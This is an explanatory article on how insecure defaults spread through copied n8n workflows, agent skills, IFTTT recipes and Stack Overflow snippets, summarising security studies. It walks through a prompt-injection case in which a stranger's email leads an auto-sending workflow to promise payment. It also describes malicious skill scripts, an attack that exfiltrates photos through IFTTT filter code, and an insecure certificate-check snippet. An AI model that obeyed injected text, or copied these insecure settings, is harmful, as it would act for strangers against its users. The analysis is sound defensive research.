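# How security defaults spread when people copy AI automation templates

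## What does a person copy when copying an automation template?

An automation template is a ready-made automation that one person publishes and others import and run. Someone who wants a reply drafted to every customer email can find a template on a public site, connect their accounts and have it running the same afternoon, without writing code. Along with the steps, they copy decisions the author made, perhaps without much thought, about which outsiders can trigger the automation, what it may do in the user's accounts, and whether anyone reviews its actions before it takes them. A security default is a setting like these that affects security and stays in force until the user changes it.

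### Recipes, workflows and skills

The simplest template is the recipe, a rule of the form "if this trigger, then that action" on the web service IFTTT. AppAdvice's *Control Your Digital Life With IFTTT's New Applets* (2016) reports that IFTTT renamed recipes "applets" that November. The first recipes had one trigger and one action, but applets can now have several actions and extra conditions, according to IFTTT's *What is an Applet*. Users turn on a rule that somebody else published and connect their accounts, without ever handling a file. IFTTT then monitors the trigger service and passes the data from each new event to the action.

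On n8n, an open-source automation platform that people can also run on their own servers, a workflow is a graph of steps called nodes. One node starts the run, others fetch, sort or send data, and some call an AI model. n8n saves the graph as a file in JSON, a plain text format. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 such files, which record each node and its parameters, the connections between nodes, and execution settings such as whether to retry after an error. To import a template, a user loads the file or pastes its text into the editor. The author's settings are copied unchanged, and the user supplies the keys to their own accounts. A careless author can publish a working key, because nodes for web requests may contain authentication headers, as n8n warns in *Export and import*. n8n also warns there that exported files include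 the names of the author's credentials.

An agent skill consists mostly of ordinary prose. It is a folder containing an instruction file, SKILL.md, that an AI agent follows with its user's permissions. The open standard for the format, Agent Skills' *Specification*, requires only a name and a description at the top of that file. The body can be any text, and the folder may also hold scripts. The agent reads the name and description of every installed skill at startup, loads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and opens the other files only when it needs them.

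To import a skill, a person puts its folder in a directory that the agent loads skills from. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, detects a new skill in an existing skills folder without a restart, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. A skill can also contain commands that Claude Code runs before the model receives the surrounding text, so the model can't screen those commands first.

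### The settings that matter for security

Six kinds of setting account for most of the security defaults that a person copies with a template. Workflows and skills can contain all six, while a recipe contains few of them beyond its choice of trigger and action.

| What the setting decides | In an n8n workflow | In an agent skill |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start it | The trigger, and any login it demands | Whether the model may start the skill unasked |
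| What it may touch | The account access each node needs | Tools the skill lists as pre-approved |
| Whether outsiders' text reaches a model | The path from the trigger to the AI nodes | Instructions to read email, web pages or files |
| Whether a person approves | A draft step, or a step that waits for an answer | Instructions to ask the user first |
| What happens on failure | Retry, continue or stop, node by node | Instructions and scripts for handling errors |
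| Which versions it uses | A version number for each node | An optional note in the metadata |

The first row matters most for workflows that start from a webhook, a web address that starts a run whenever something calls it. n8n's *Webhook* lists four ways to check the caller and a fifth option, "None". *Webhook Node*, n8n's code for the first version of this node, makes "none" the default. A forum user, skull99, noticed the same default on new webhooks and asked for a way to change it to avoid exposing webhooks by accident; one reply suggested filing a feature request. n8n does generate a random address for each new webhook, which gives some protection because a stranger has to learn the address first.

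One problem with permissions is overprivilege, which means holding more of them than the task needs. Google advises developers to request the narrowest Gmail access that will work, but some users of n8n's built-in Gmail connection reported that it requested more than they needed. In *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ*, sondre wanted a workflow that could only read mail, but got an error until they also granted permission to send it. Another forum member explained that the built-in connection adds the wider permissions automatically. In *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a user who only needed to send mail found that Google also listed permissions to read and modify it. Other members suggested that sondre set up a custom connection and build each Gmail operation by hand, which is little help to someone who wants a ready-made template.

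The third row is about prompt injection, which is text from an outsider that an AI model treats as an instruction. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text, so it can mistake a sentence in the material for an instruction. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Not What You've Signed Up For* by planting instructions in content that Microsoft's Bing Chat would read. The risk in a template depends on whether it passes text that strangers can write, such as an email, to a model whose output can lead to an action.

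Some failure settings affect security as well as reliability, because they determine what happens when a security check breaks. For example, n8n lets the user put a condition on a webhook so that only matching requests start the workflow. If n8n can't evaluate the condition, perhaps because of a typing error, it logs a warning and lets the request through, which engineers call failing open.

Some of these settings originate with the platform rather than the template's author. The "None" on a webhook is n8n's default, and it becomes the template's setting when an author publishes without changing it. The wide Gmail permissions come from the platform alone. Platform defaults also change even when nobody edits the template. According to n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes*, version 3.0, in early access, will by default no longer load add-on nodes that n8n hasn't verified. It also won't activate a workflow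 with a Slack trigger until the user supplies the secret used to verify that requests come from Slack.

A bug in the platform's software is a separate problem. If a bug in n8n let callers bypass webhook authentication, it would endanger users whose templates required authentication, and n8n could fix it with an update. That update would not secure a webhook whose authentication was set to "None".

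### One template, step by step

Supira's *Gmail email classifier with GPT-4 auto-generated draft replies* is a public n8n template for small businesses and freelancers. The workflow checks Gmail for new messages every 15 minutes. Tang and colleagues point out that this interval appears in the JSON file but not in the picture of the workflow. A model sorts each message into a category such as High Priority, Inquiry or Finance/Billing, and the workflow applies the matching Gmail label. It then sends the body of the email to GPT-4 with a prompt written for that category. The last node saves GPT-4's reply as a draft in the original thread, where the user can read, correct and send it.

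Suppose a user gets tired of opening drafts and wants the replies to go out automatically. The workflow saves a draft using the resource "Draft" and the operation "Create", as described in n8n's *Draft Operations*. To send a reply instead, the user changes these to "Message" and "Reply" and fills in the ID of the message to answer, according to n8n's *Message Operations*. The workflow already has that ID because it needs it to apply the label, so the edit takes a minute or so.

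After a user switches the workflow from drafting replies to sending them, it still runs, and its diagram still ends in a Gmail node. Google doesn't ask for new consent, because the permission to manage drafts also allows sending, and Google lists no permission that covers drafts alone. If the user tests the workflow by sending it a message, they get a sensible reply.

After the edit, nobody reads the reply before it is sent. Suppose a stranger sends what looks like an invoice, with a line telling whoever answers to confirm the amount and promise payment by Friday. The model files it under Finance/Billing. The template's prompt for that category already asks for a reply confirming amounts, due dates and invoice numbers, so the stranger's instruction adds little to what the model would do anyway. The original template would leave an odd draft in the user's mailbox, but the edited one sends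 the stranger a written confirmation from the user's own address. The damage is limited because the model sees only the incoming email and so can't forward the rest of the mailbox. A busy person may send a draft unread, but the chance to review it was the only check in the workflow.

The check is also easy to overlook. An approval gate is a step at which a person must agree before the automation acts. n8n offers an explicit one, which sends a message and waits until the recipient clicks a button. Supira's template doesn't use that node, and its gate is only a side effect of choosing "Draft". Tang and colleagues found human control to be relatively uncommon, but they looked for approval nodes and explicit phrases, so their count could miss a gate like this one. If the user who made the edit publishes the result as a "fully automatic" version, the next person to import it gets a template that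 sends by default and may never learn that there was a draft step.

### Copies, references and planted flaws

Importing an n8n template makes a separate copy that its holder must update. ScraperNode's *Gmail email classifier with GPT-4 auto-generated draft replies* is also a copy, a third-party page with Supira's description and a workflow file to download. If Supira corrects the template on n8n's site, people who imported it earlier keep the old version, and visitors to ScraperNode get the correction only if ScraperNode fetches the template again. n8n has a newer package format for moving work between installations, and importing a package a second time updates the existing workflow in place, but someone still has to import it.

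A reference, by contrast, points to a published version that its publisher can replace or fix. Users receive corrections automatically, along with anything else released by the publisher or by someone who has stolen the publisher's password. Pinning a reference to one exact version limits this, and the reference then behaves much like a copy until someone changes it to another version. On IFTTT, the user turns on a rule that the publisher keeps, but the publisher can't change its trigger or action after publication. The publisher can only archive the rule, which ends other users' access.

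Importing an n8n workflow copies the author's settings, but the workflow's nodes refer to program code that belongs to the user's installation. When the user upgrades n8n, that code improves while the settings mostly stay the same.

A flaw in a template may be accidental or deliberate. An author might test a webhook without a login and forget to add one, or might publish a useful skill with a script that uploads the user's saved passwords. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) cites security audits that found both exploitable vulnerabilities and malicious payloads in skills written by the community. Both kinds of flaw may do the same harm to the person who imports the template, but the remedies differ, because an honest author will heed a warning and a dishonest one will look for a way around it. Reading the file doesn't always reveal the author's intent. A skill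 that lists every tool as pre-approved may come from a lazy author or from an attacker who plans to exploit that access later.

### Why newcomers keep the settings

People tend to keep the default, the option that applies if they do nothing, even when the choice matters far more than a workflow's settings. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was "not a donor", 42 percent agreed to donate, and when it was "donor", 82 percent stayed donors. With no default, 79 percent chose to donate, so the "not a donor" default shifted choices much more than the "donor" default did. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they declined. Participation rose from 49 to 86 percent among employees of similar tenure.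 Many of those enrolled also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

Johnson and Goldstein give three reasons why people keep defaults: changing a default takes effort, people read it as a recommendation, and giving up what they already have feels like a loss. The first two readily apply to templates. A newcomer would have to find the setting and understand it before changing it. They also chose the template because its author seemed to know more than they did.

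Neither study is about software, and the comparison isn't exact. Some people pick Supira's template because it saves drafts, so for them keeping the setting is a real choice. But the people in the donor experiment were shown the question, whereas somebody who imports a workflow may never see the setting. Supira's setup instructions tell the user to connect the two accounts, replace the placeholder label IDs and check that drafts appear, all of which are necessary to get the workflow working. An unsafe setting doesn't stop a workflow from running, so the user has no reason to look for one during setup. Gao and colleagues found that 53 percent of agent skills are never modified after adoption, which is consistent with most people stopping once the template works.

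## How did insecure code spread from Stack Overflow, and have AI assistants changed this?

Programmers copied working code from strangers long before anyone shared n8n workflows. Posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site that opened in 2008, often include snippets, which are a few lines of code that readers can paste into their own programs. Like an imported workflow, a pasted snippet is a separate copy that includes its author's security choices. Researchers have found insecure snippets in a great many apps, but it is harder to show that they came from Stack Overflow. The studies below examined code that people posted, so they offer little direct evidence about AI assistants.

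### Insecure snippets in Android apps

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched 1.3 million free Android apps for snippets from Stack Overflow. They drew the snippets from about two million questions and answers on Android programming, posted up to March 2016. They kept only the 3,834 distinct snippets that used a known security library, for example to encrypt data or connect securely to a server.

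Two reviewers labelled the 1,360 snippets that came from answers as secure or insecure, and a third settled disagreements. They called a snippet insecure only when the flaw was obvious, such as an encryption key written into the code. If a snippet left the key size to the developer, or broke good practice without being easy to exploit, they called it secure. The team then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to sort snippets by their words and symbols. In the best of five test runs, it caught 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones. In total, the team counted 1,161 snippets as insecure, about 30 percent.

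Matching the snippets to apps was difficult because Google Play distributes apps in compiled form, while snippets are fragments of source code. Fischer and colleagues converted both into a common form and mapped which instructions used data from which others. They then reduced each map to a list of counts and compared the lists position by position, dividing the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. If a snippet had counts of 4, 2 and 1 and an app had 4, 2 and 2, the similarity would be 7/8, or 87.5 percent, below the 91 percent they required. The app also had to contain all the snippet's fixed values, such as the name of a cipher, and all its calls to security libraries. A copied snippet would therefore still match if the developer had renamed its variables, but not if they had switched to a better cipher.

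| Android apps | Number | Share of all apps |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 1,305,820 | 100% |
| With a security-related snippet | 200,672 | 15.4% |
| With at least one insecure snippet | 196,403 | 15.0% |
| With an insecure snippet other than the most common one | 43,941 | 3.4% |

Fischer and colleagues also report that 97.9 percent of the apps with a security-related snippet (196,403 of 200,672) had at least one insecure snippet. Most apps contained no security-related snippet, so the share of all apps with an insecure one was 15 percent. The 97.9 percent figure is so high because one insecure snippet appeared in 180,388 apps, even though the team rated about 70 percent of the security-related snippets on Stack Overflow secure.

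That snippet turns off a check on the server's identity by replacing it with an empty one. When an app opens a secure connection, the server presents a certificate, and Android by default checks that the certificate is genuine. The snippet's central line, slightly shortened, appears below with a secure alternative.

```java
// Insecure: the check does nothing, so every certificate passes
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) { }

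// Secure: supply no replacement, so the system's own check applies
sslContext.init(null, null, null);
```

With the insecure version, an attacker who controls the network, perhaps in a café, can pose as the user's bank and read whatever the app sends while the app works normally. Here the platform's default was safe, and the copied code switched it off. Fischer and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which developers admitted disabling the check for testing and forgetting to restore it.

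Some encryption snippets were insecure because of the platform's own default. They specified the AES cipher without a mode of operation, so the software defaulted to ECB, a weak mode that encrypts identical blocks of data identically. Developers may not have known they could choose a mode. A snippet that used AES in ECB mode appeared in 18,000 apps.

The results varied by subject. For secure connections, Fischer and colleagues found insecure snippets in 183,268 apps and secure ones in only 441. For hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint, they found insecure snippets in 14 apps and secure ones in 4,012. Copying seems to have spread secure code too, at least where people found secure code to copy.

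### Did the apps get the code from Stack Overflow?

The most common snippet also has the least certain origin. Its methods are empty, so Fischer and colleagues had no code in them to map and compare. They instead looked for empty methods with the standard names that Android uses for certificate checks. That search would also match apps whose developers had emptied those methods without visiting Stack Overflow. The 180,388 figure is therefore better evidence of how many apps had disabled the check than of how many had copied the snippet.

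Of the apps with insecure connection code, 182,659 matched a snippet from a question and only 22,040 matched one from an answer. People often post questions about code they already have, so some of this code may have moved from apps to Stack Overflow rather than the other way around.

Fischer and colleagues accept that the apps and the posts could both have drawn on a third source. They still think Stack Overflow is the likely origin, partly because insecure snippets with more views appeared in more apps. Among insecure answers, the quarter found in the most apps averaged 11,915 views, against 7,805 for the quarter found in the fewest. Copying would produce this pattern, but a common programming problem would also lead to more views and more apps with the same code.

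They also found that snippets with security warnings in the comments appeared in more apps than snippets without them. The most common snippet had such warnings. This is probably because popular posts attract both critics and copiers, since warnings seem unlikely to encourage copying. Still, the warnings clearly didn't stop people from copying the code.

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment, first published in 2016, that tests the cause more directly. They gave 54 people with Android experience, mostly students, four programming tasks and 20 to 30 minutes for each. One group could consult only Stack Overflow, another only Android's official documentation, a third only two books, and a fourth could use anything. The instructions didn't mention security. In one task, participants had to connect to a server whose certificate didn't match its address. This caused an error,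 which they could make disappear by accepting every certificate.

| What participants could use | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Two books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Anything | 29 | 19 | 10 |

The Stack Overflow group and the official documentation group were nearly the same size, with 14 and 13 people, and produced the same number of secure solutions. The Stack Overflow group produced 14 more working solutions and 14 more insecure ones. Stack Overflow therefore helped people finish, but on balance the extra solutions were insecure. The readers of the two books did well on both functionality and security, which suggests that people don't have to give up security to get working code. However, only one participant who was free to choose their resources opened a book.

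Both the documentation and the books led to a significantly higher share of secure solutions than Stack Overflow did. The difference between the Stack Overflow and free-choice groups could have been due to chance. Acar and colleagues noticed that participants who could choose their sources often began with the official documentation, then pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow as time ran out. Some knew they shouldn't, including one who said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the snippet anyway.

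Professional experience didn't help much with security. On average, 69 percent of the professionals' working solutions were secure, compared with 66 percent for everyone else, but the study included only 14 professionals. Acar and colleagues judged 41 of the Stack Overflow discussions that participants visited to be relevant to the tasks. Of the 20 that contained working code, ten had only insecure code, and just three of those ten discussed the security consequences.

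The researchers decided which source each group could use, so the difference is unlikely to come from careless programmers preferring Stack Overflow. This makes the experiment much stronger evidence of cause than finding a matching snippet in an app. However, participants worked in a laboratory under a time limit, unlike in an ordinary workplace, and they may have cared less about an invented app than about their own.

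Insecure example code also appears outside Stack Overflow. For *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017) ran six Google searches that a beginner in web programming might try, such as "php mysql user query". They read the first five results of each and found vulnerable code in nine of the 30. Six of those contained SQL injection, a flaw that lets a visitor type part of a database command into a form and have the database run it.

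Unruh and colleagues then searched 64,415 projects written in PHP, a web programming language, for code with the same structure as the flawed tutorials. They found 820 matches and confirmed by hand that 117 were vulnerable. Eight of these were replicas of code from one tutorial, which had appeared on the first page of Google results.

The other 109 are weaker evidence of copying. Two programmers can make the same simple mistake independently, and the search also found flaws the tutorials didn't contain. One pattern taken from an SQL injection found a different flaw, which let a visitor choose which file the server opened. But the method missed any copy with an extra line inserted between the original ones, so there may have been more than eight copies. All eight were in little-known projects. The more popular projects tended to use newer database tools that resist the classic form of SQL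 injection, so those tools may have protected programmers who had read the same tutorials.

### From Stack Overflow to GitHub

Researchers can trace copying more easily on GitHub, a site where programmers publish their source code. Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, reviewed 72,483 C++ snippets that at least one GitHub project had reused. They found 99 vulnerable snippets, which had reached 2,859 projects. (A later paper that cites this study gives 69 snippets and about the same number of projects.)

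Verdi and colleagues looked at C++ code of every kind and found that about one snippet in 700 was vulnerable. The rate in the Android study was 30 percent, but the two aren't comparable because Fischer and colleagues considered only code that used security libraries, where mistakes are both likely and serious. In both studies, a small number of bad snippets reached a large number of projects. Each vulnerable C++ snippet appeared in an average of about 29 projects.

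Many people who copy code also lose track of where it came from. In a survey of 122 Stack Overflow users cited by Verdi and colleagues, about half said they had copied code without naming the original post. Someone who inherits such a project can't easily find out whether anyone has since reported a problem with the copied code.

Stack Overflow users can edit old posts, so code copied from them can become outdated. In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, Jallow, Schilling and colleagues compared the edit histories of 1.5 million snippets with the code of 11,479 popular GitHub projects. They found outdated versions of snippets in 2,109 of them. Most of the edits were unrelated to security, but 43 projects lacked a fix for a known bug or vulnerability.

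One of these was Apache Lucene-Solr, widely used search software. A developer added a Stack Overflow snippet to it in January 2012. Years later a reader pointed out that the snippet could let an attacker obtain confidential data, and in March 2021 somebody corrected the post. Jallow and colleagues found the old version still in the project. The warning didn't exist when the developer copied the code, so reading the comments more carefully would hardly have helped.

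The delay was long in other cases too. On average, the first security warning appeared 1,060 days after a project adopted the snippet, and the correction took another 296 days. In 2019, Fischer and others tested warnings that appear when someone copies code, but these can't flag flaws that nobody has noticed yet.

Only 43 of the 11,479 projects were affected, so the study doesn't show that stale snippets are a leading cause of insecure software. But the method could detect a missed fix only if somebody had corrected the post and left a comment or note about it, so the count excludes flaws that nobody had corrected. The affected projects were also popular, and other programmers had copied each one about 1,085 times on average.

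### Do the older findings still hold?

Stack Overflow posts change, so a finding from 2016 may no longer be true. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six earlier studies with newer data, and four gave significantly different results.

The newer data looked better for Python but worse for C and C++. The share of Python questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1 percent in the earlier study to 4.9 percent in the newer data. For C and C++, the share of flawed snippets that had never been edited rose from 69 percent in the original study to 81 percent in the repeat. The original researchers had also concluded that editing tended to make code safer, but among flawed snippets with three or more edits, the share that had improved fell from 41.8 percent in the original study to 7.4 percent in the repeat.

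Some of these differences may come from the tools and not from Stack Overflow. Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of the scanner that looks for flaws in C and C++, and it may detect more of them. They also retested a program for finding insecure posts. In the original evaluation, 91 percent of the posts it flagged really were insecure, compared with 11 percent in the retest. The program may never have worked as well as first reported, because when Jallow and Bugiel ran it on the old data, they got more than twice as many insecure posts as the original evaluation had.

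Only the two studies by Fischer's team held up, although Jallow and Bugiel could not check them fully. They couldn't obtain the classifier, so they followed the snippets that the team had already labelled. They traced 2,370 snippets from the first study, of which 687 were insecure. By September 2023, seven years later, Stack Overflow users had fixed nine of those.

Nine is a very low number for a site where anyone can comment and suggest edits. Jallow and Bugiel suspect that few users know enough about encryption to spot the mistakes. They estimate that the number of insecure snippets has risen, because answers on these subjects had grown by nearly 88 percent. But they counted subject tags without examining the code, and they couldn't say whether newer snippets are any safer.

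Across Stack Overflow, people raised security problems far more often than they visibly fixed them. About 3.1 million posts had at least one comment about security, but only 98,000 of those (3 percent) also had an edit whose description mentioned security. The true share of fixes must be higher, because most people who edit code on the site leave the description blank.

### What might change when an AI assistant writes the code

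Many people now ask an AI assistant questions they would once have searched for on Stack Overflow. Jallow and Bugiel suggest this as a possible reason why fewer new snippets are appearing. But this shift can't have started the decline, because the number of new Java and JavaScript snippets had been falling since 2018, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022.

The studies above show how unsafe code spread before AI assistants, and some of the same conditions probably still apply. But none of them tested code written by an assistant, so they can't establish whether assistants make more or fewer unsafe choices than Stack Overflow's users did.

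People still judge code by whether it works. In the experiment by Acar and colleagues, most participants didn't mention security while they worked, and only four searched for the words "secure" or "security". Somebody who asks an assistant to get rid of a certificate error may be just as satisfied with an empty check. They may also be less able to recognise the problem, since an assistant can build an app for someone who doesn't read code.

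Another concern is that many apps can share the same flaw. One snippet could match 180,388 apps because so many developers had the same problem and disabled the same check. An AI app builder could repeat a flaw this way by itself. For example, it might give every new app a database that any visitor can read until the owner adds a rule. Every app whose owner leaves this setting alone would then have the same hole, and an attacker who found it in one app would know where to look in the others. This risk is plausible, but we can't tell from the Stack Overflow studies how common it is.

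Assistants also remove the public discussion around a piece of code, so strangers can't leave warnings as they can under a Stack Overflow answer. This may be a small loss, given that Stack Overflow users fixed only nine of 687 insecure snippets in seven years. The company behind an assistant can change the advice that everyone receives from then on, which Stack Overflow's volunteers couldn't do. Apps built on the earlier advice would still keep their flaws, much as Lucene-Solr kept its old snippet.

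Some assistants may also look up community templates and adapt them to a user's request, which means they could copy insecure settings just as people do. If an assistant finds an n8n workflow whose webhook has authentication set to "None", it could add a login or reproduce the setting. If the user asks for a fully automatic version of an email template, it could remove the draft step. Someone would have to count such cases to know whether assistants more often add safeguards or leave them out.

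The experiment by Acar and colleagues would be a good model for such a count. Researchers could give one group an assistant and another group Stack Overflow, set them the same tasks without mentioning security, and score functionality and security separately. Separate scores matter because an assistant that helps more people finish could increase the number of both secure and insecure programs.

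## How dangerous were shared recipes on IFTTT and Zapier?

Someone who turns on an IFTTT recipe sees a title and the names of the services it connects, while a programmer who copies a snippet from Stack Overflow can read the code. Each service may be safe on its own, and any danger often comes from connecting them. Researchers have studied this mostly on IFTTT, where their estimates of the share of risky recipes range from roughly a tenth to about half, mainly because they counted different things as dangerous. They did much less testing on Zapier, a similar service for connecting apps.

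### Which flows are safe?

For *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017) used another team's collection of the recipes that IFTTT users had shared publicly by May 2016. They merged recipes with the same trigger and action, which left 19,323 unique ones. They then labeled each trigger and action for secrecy (who can find out about the event) and integrity (who can cause it).

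The labels form a lattice, which is a ranking in which some items have no order between them:

```text
Secrecy:    public → restricted online / restricted physical → private

Integrity:  trusted → trusted other → restricted online / restricted physical
            → untrusted group → untrusted
```

A recipe is safe if its trigger and action have the same label, or if information moves from left to right. For example, a recipe may copy public news into a private diary, but not the reverse. A recipe that moves information from right to left violates secrecy or integrity, depending on the lattice.

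"Restricted online" means a limited circle such as the user's Facebook friends, and "restricted physical" means people nearby, such as those in the user's home. Neither ranks above the other, so a flow between them is also a violation. "Trusted other" covers sources that outsiders would find hard to manipulate, such as a weather service or The New York Times. An "untrusted group" is a set of strangers who together can cause an event, such as voters on a public forum.

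A recipe that saves every email attachment to Google Drive moves private mail into a folder that may be private or shared with family or colleagues. The action therefore has two possible secrecy labels, and only the shared one would mean a leak, which makes this a "maybe" secrecy violation. The recipe definitely violates integrity, because anyone who knows the user's address can send an attachment, while only the user and the people who share the folder should be able to put files in it. A malicious attachment would reach every device that syncs with the folder, and the user might open it there without seeing the suspicious email it came with.

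Another recipe sets a phone's wallpaper to the top-voted photo on a Reddit photography forum. The photo is already public, so no secret leaks. But strangers choose it by voting, and only the phone's owner should be able to change the wallpaper, so this is also a definite integrity violation. The worst likely outcome is an embarrassing picture. The lattice puts this recipe in the same category as the attachment recipe because it ranks only who has control, not how much damage they could do.

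| Violation | Including "maybe" cases | Definite cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity only | 4,432 (22.9%) | 3,605 (18.7%) |
| Secrecy only | 3,220 (16.7%) | 1,927 (10.0%) |
| Both | 1,985 (10.3%) | 1,618 (8.4%) |
| Any violation | 9,637 (49.9%) | 7,150 (37.0%) |

The 49.9 percent is a share of recipe designs, and each counts once whether ten or 100,000 people used it. Surbatovich and colleagues also found no correlation between how often people shared a recipe and whether it was unsafe.

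Many of the violations were mild. The most common kind of integrity violation went from "trusted other" to "trusted", such as when a new article on a news site changes something in the user's account. Most secrecy leaks went to a limited group, and only 16 percent to the general public.

Surbatovich and colleagues also examined a random sample of 200 violating recipes to judge what harm each could do. They could think of no realistic harm for just over a third. If that holds for the rest, roughly 30 percent of all the recipes could plausibly hurt someone, mostly through embarrassment or leaked personal information. About 13 percent of the violating recipes could harm devices or online accounts, and about 10 percent posed a physical risk. One of these turned off the lights when the last family member left home, which could show a burglar that the house was empty.

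Recipes can also trigger each other. One recipe saves any Facebook photo the user is tagged in to an album on their phone, and another posts every new photo in that album publicly on Flickr. If both are on, anyone who can tag the user on Facebook can publish a picture in their Flickr account. Surbatovich and colleagues didn't know which recipes people combined, so they simulated accounts with 30 recipes each. These accounts contained 1.2 or 1.7 such chains on average, depending on how the team picked the recipes.

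### What happened in real accounts?

Several of the same researchers later checked the method against recipes that people had in their own accounts. Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020), in *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, collected 732 recipes from 28 people and asked them about their experiences. A few recipes had several actions, so the team split the full set into 743 rules with one trigger and one action each.

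The 2017 labels covered only 158 of these rules, because IFTTT had added so many services. Of those 158, 35 percent had a potential violation. The team then relabelled everything and refined the lattice, for instance by separating a small trusted household from the much larger circle of a user's Facebook friends. With the new labels, 57 percent of all the rules had a potential violation, more than in the original study.

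Next, Cobb and colleagues looked at what the rules were for. They read the rules' titles, grouped similar triggers and actions, and used what participants had told them about their sharing settings.

| Type of violation | Rules with a potential violation | Rules with a realistic or serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 269 (36.2%) | Just over 3% of all rules |
| Integrity | 319 (42.9%) | 8.6% of all rules |

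Even the right-hand column includes some unknowns, because about two-thirds of the rules with a serious integrity risk started an automation on another service, and the team couldn't see what that automation did.

One reason for the gap is that Surbatovich and colleagues allowed for the possibility that cloud folders were shared. Cobb and colleagues asked about 41 rules that used Google Drive, Google Sheets or Dropbox, and every participant said the folder or document was private. Similarly, a rule that sends an email looks like a leak even though people often send the email to themselves.

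The lattice is also strict about outside sources. A rule triggered by a price change at Best Buy, an electronics shop, counts as an integrity violation if it does something only the user should be able to do. But Best Buy is very unlikely to change a price just to trigger someone's recipe. Of the 319 rules with a potential integrity violation, 71 had this kind of trigger. Whatever the trigger, 204 of the 319 only added to a log or notified the user.

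Cobb and colleagues may have slightly underestimated the risk of logging recipes. They counted rules that save files to Dropbox as logging, so the attachment recipe would probably qualify too, and it could still put malware on a laptop. When asked how they would feel if a recipe took away their control over files from email or social media, possibly spreading malware, survey participants answered "very upset" for 32 of 46 recipes.

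The lattice method also assumes that attackers know the rule. One participant could disarm an alarm by saying a phrase to Google Assistant, but a burglar would first have to learn the phrase. The assumption exaggerates the danger of rules that people made for themselves, but it is more reasonable for a shared recipe, which anyone can look up on IFTTT's site. An attacker would still have to find out who uses the recipe and with which settings.

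Four participants reported harm or recipes that didn't work as intended, but none of these problems came from a secrecy or integrity violation. One man's door unlocked while he was at Disneyland because his phone hadn't yet determined its location and IFTTT registered him as being at home. Another participant set up a recipe incorrectly and flooded his Twitter account with posts.

Cobb and colleagues also noticed a risk that the lattice method misses. Many recipes monitor other people, such as relatives, neighbours or a babysitter, who may not know about it. A recipe that records when the front door locks also records when each family member comes home. In total, 162 rules, or 22 percent, used triggers that other people were especially likely to set off, and the lattice method had classified 53 of those rules as safe.

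These 28 people were not typical newcomers, since the team recruited them on home-automation forums and required at least five recipes each. Twenty-seven were men, and 26 had a degree. Others dropped out, mostly because they didn't want to install the browser extension that collected their recipes, so the most privacy-conscious people may be missing. Most importantly for shared templates, 25 of the 28 had created some of their recipes themselves, and 16 preferred to do so. People who only turn on other people's recipes may understand those recipes less well, so the low percentages may not apply to them.

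Neither study counted attacks. The 49.9 percent figure covers recipes whose design could harm some user in some situation, while the lower figures reflect the researchers' judgement of the danger to 28 particular users. The lower figures are probably better estimates of the harm to ordinary users. The broader criterion behind the 49.9 percent is useful for finding recipes to examine more closely, but if IFTTT put a warning on half of its recipes, people would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

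### What if the recipe's author is the attacker?

Both studies assume that a recipe works as described. For *A Principled Approach to Securing IoT Apps*, Bastys (2018) worked with Musard Balliu and Andrei Sabelfeld to find out what a dishonest recipe author could do.

An IFTTT recipe can contain filter code, a short program that runs between the trigger and the action, for example to add the date to a photo's name. At the time, users couldn't read this code or find out whether a recipe had any. A recipe's author couldn't change its trigger or action after publishing it, but could change its filter code and hidden settings at any time, and IFTTT didn't notify users. A recipe could be harmless when people turned it on and become malicious later. This can't happen to an imported n8n workflow, because it is a separate copy.

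Bastys demonstrated an attack with a recipe that backs up iPhone photos to Google Drive. A real recipe with this function had about 97,000 users. IFTTT stored each new photo on its own server at a random web address, then gave Google Drive that address to fetch the photo from. The malicious filter code replaced this address with that of the attacker's server and attached the photo's real address. When Google Drive contacted the attacker's server, the server recorded the real address, fetched the photo and passed it on. The photo appeared in the user's folder as usual, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

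In another version, the recipe sent the user an email containing an invisible image. When the user opened the email, their mail program requested the image from the attacker's server, and the request contained the user's private notes.

Bastys analysed 279,828 published recipes from a dataset collected in May 2017. In 30 percent of them, the trigger supplied private data and the action could be used to send it to an attacker. About 8 million users had installed these recipes, and third parties had written 99 percent of them. The count is based only on triggers and actions, so it doesn't show how many authors had added malicious code. Bastys ran the attacks only in private recipes on test accounts.

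Authors could also tamper with data in 98 percent of recipes. For example, they could change one digit in each phone number that a recipe copied to a spreadsheet. Bastys considered this less serious than stealing private data, because the user can eventually notice the changes.

The context that reassured Cobb and colleagues doesn't protect users from a dishonest recipe author. If a user backs up photos to a private folder, outsiders can't see them there, but malicious filter code can still send them elsewhere. The 30 percent figure therefore measures a separate danger and is not a correction of the 49.9 percent figure.

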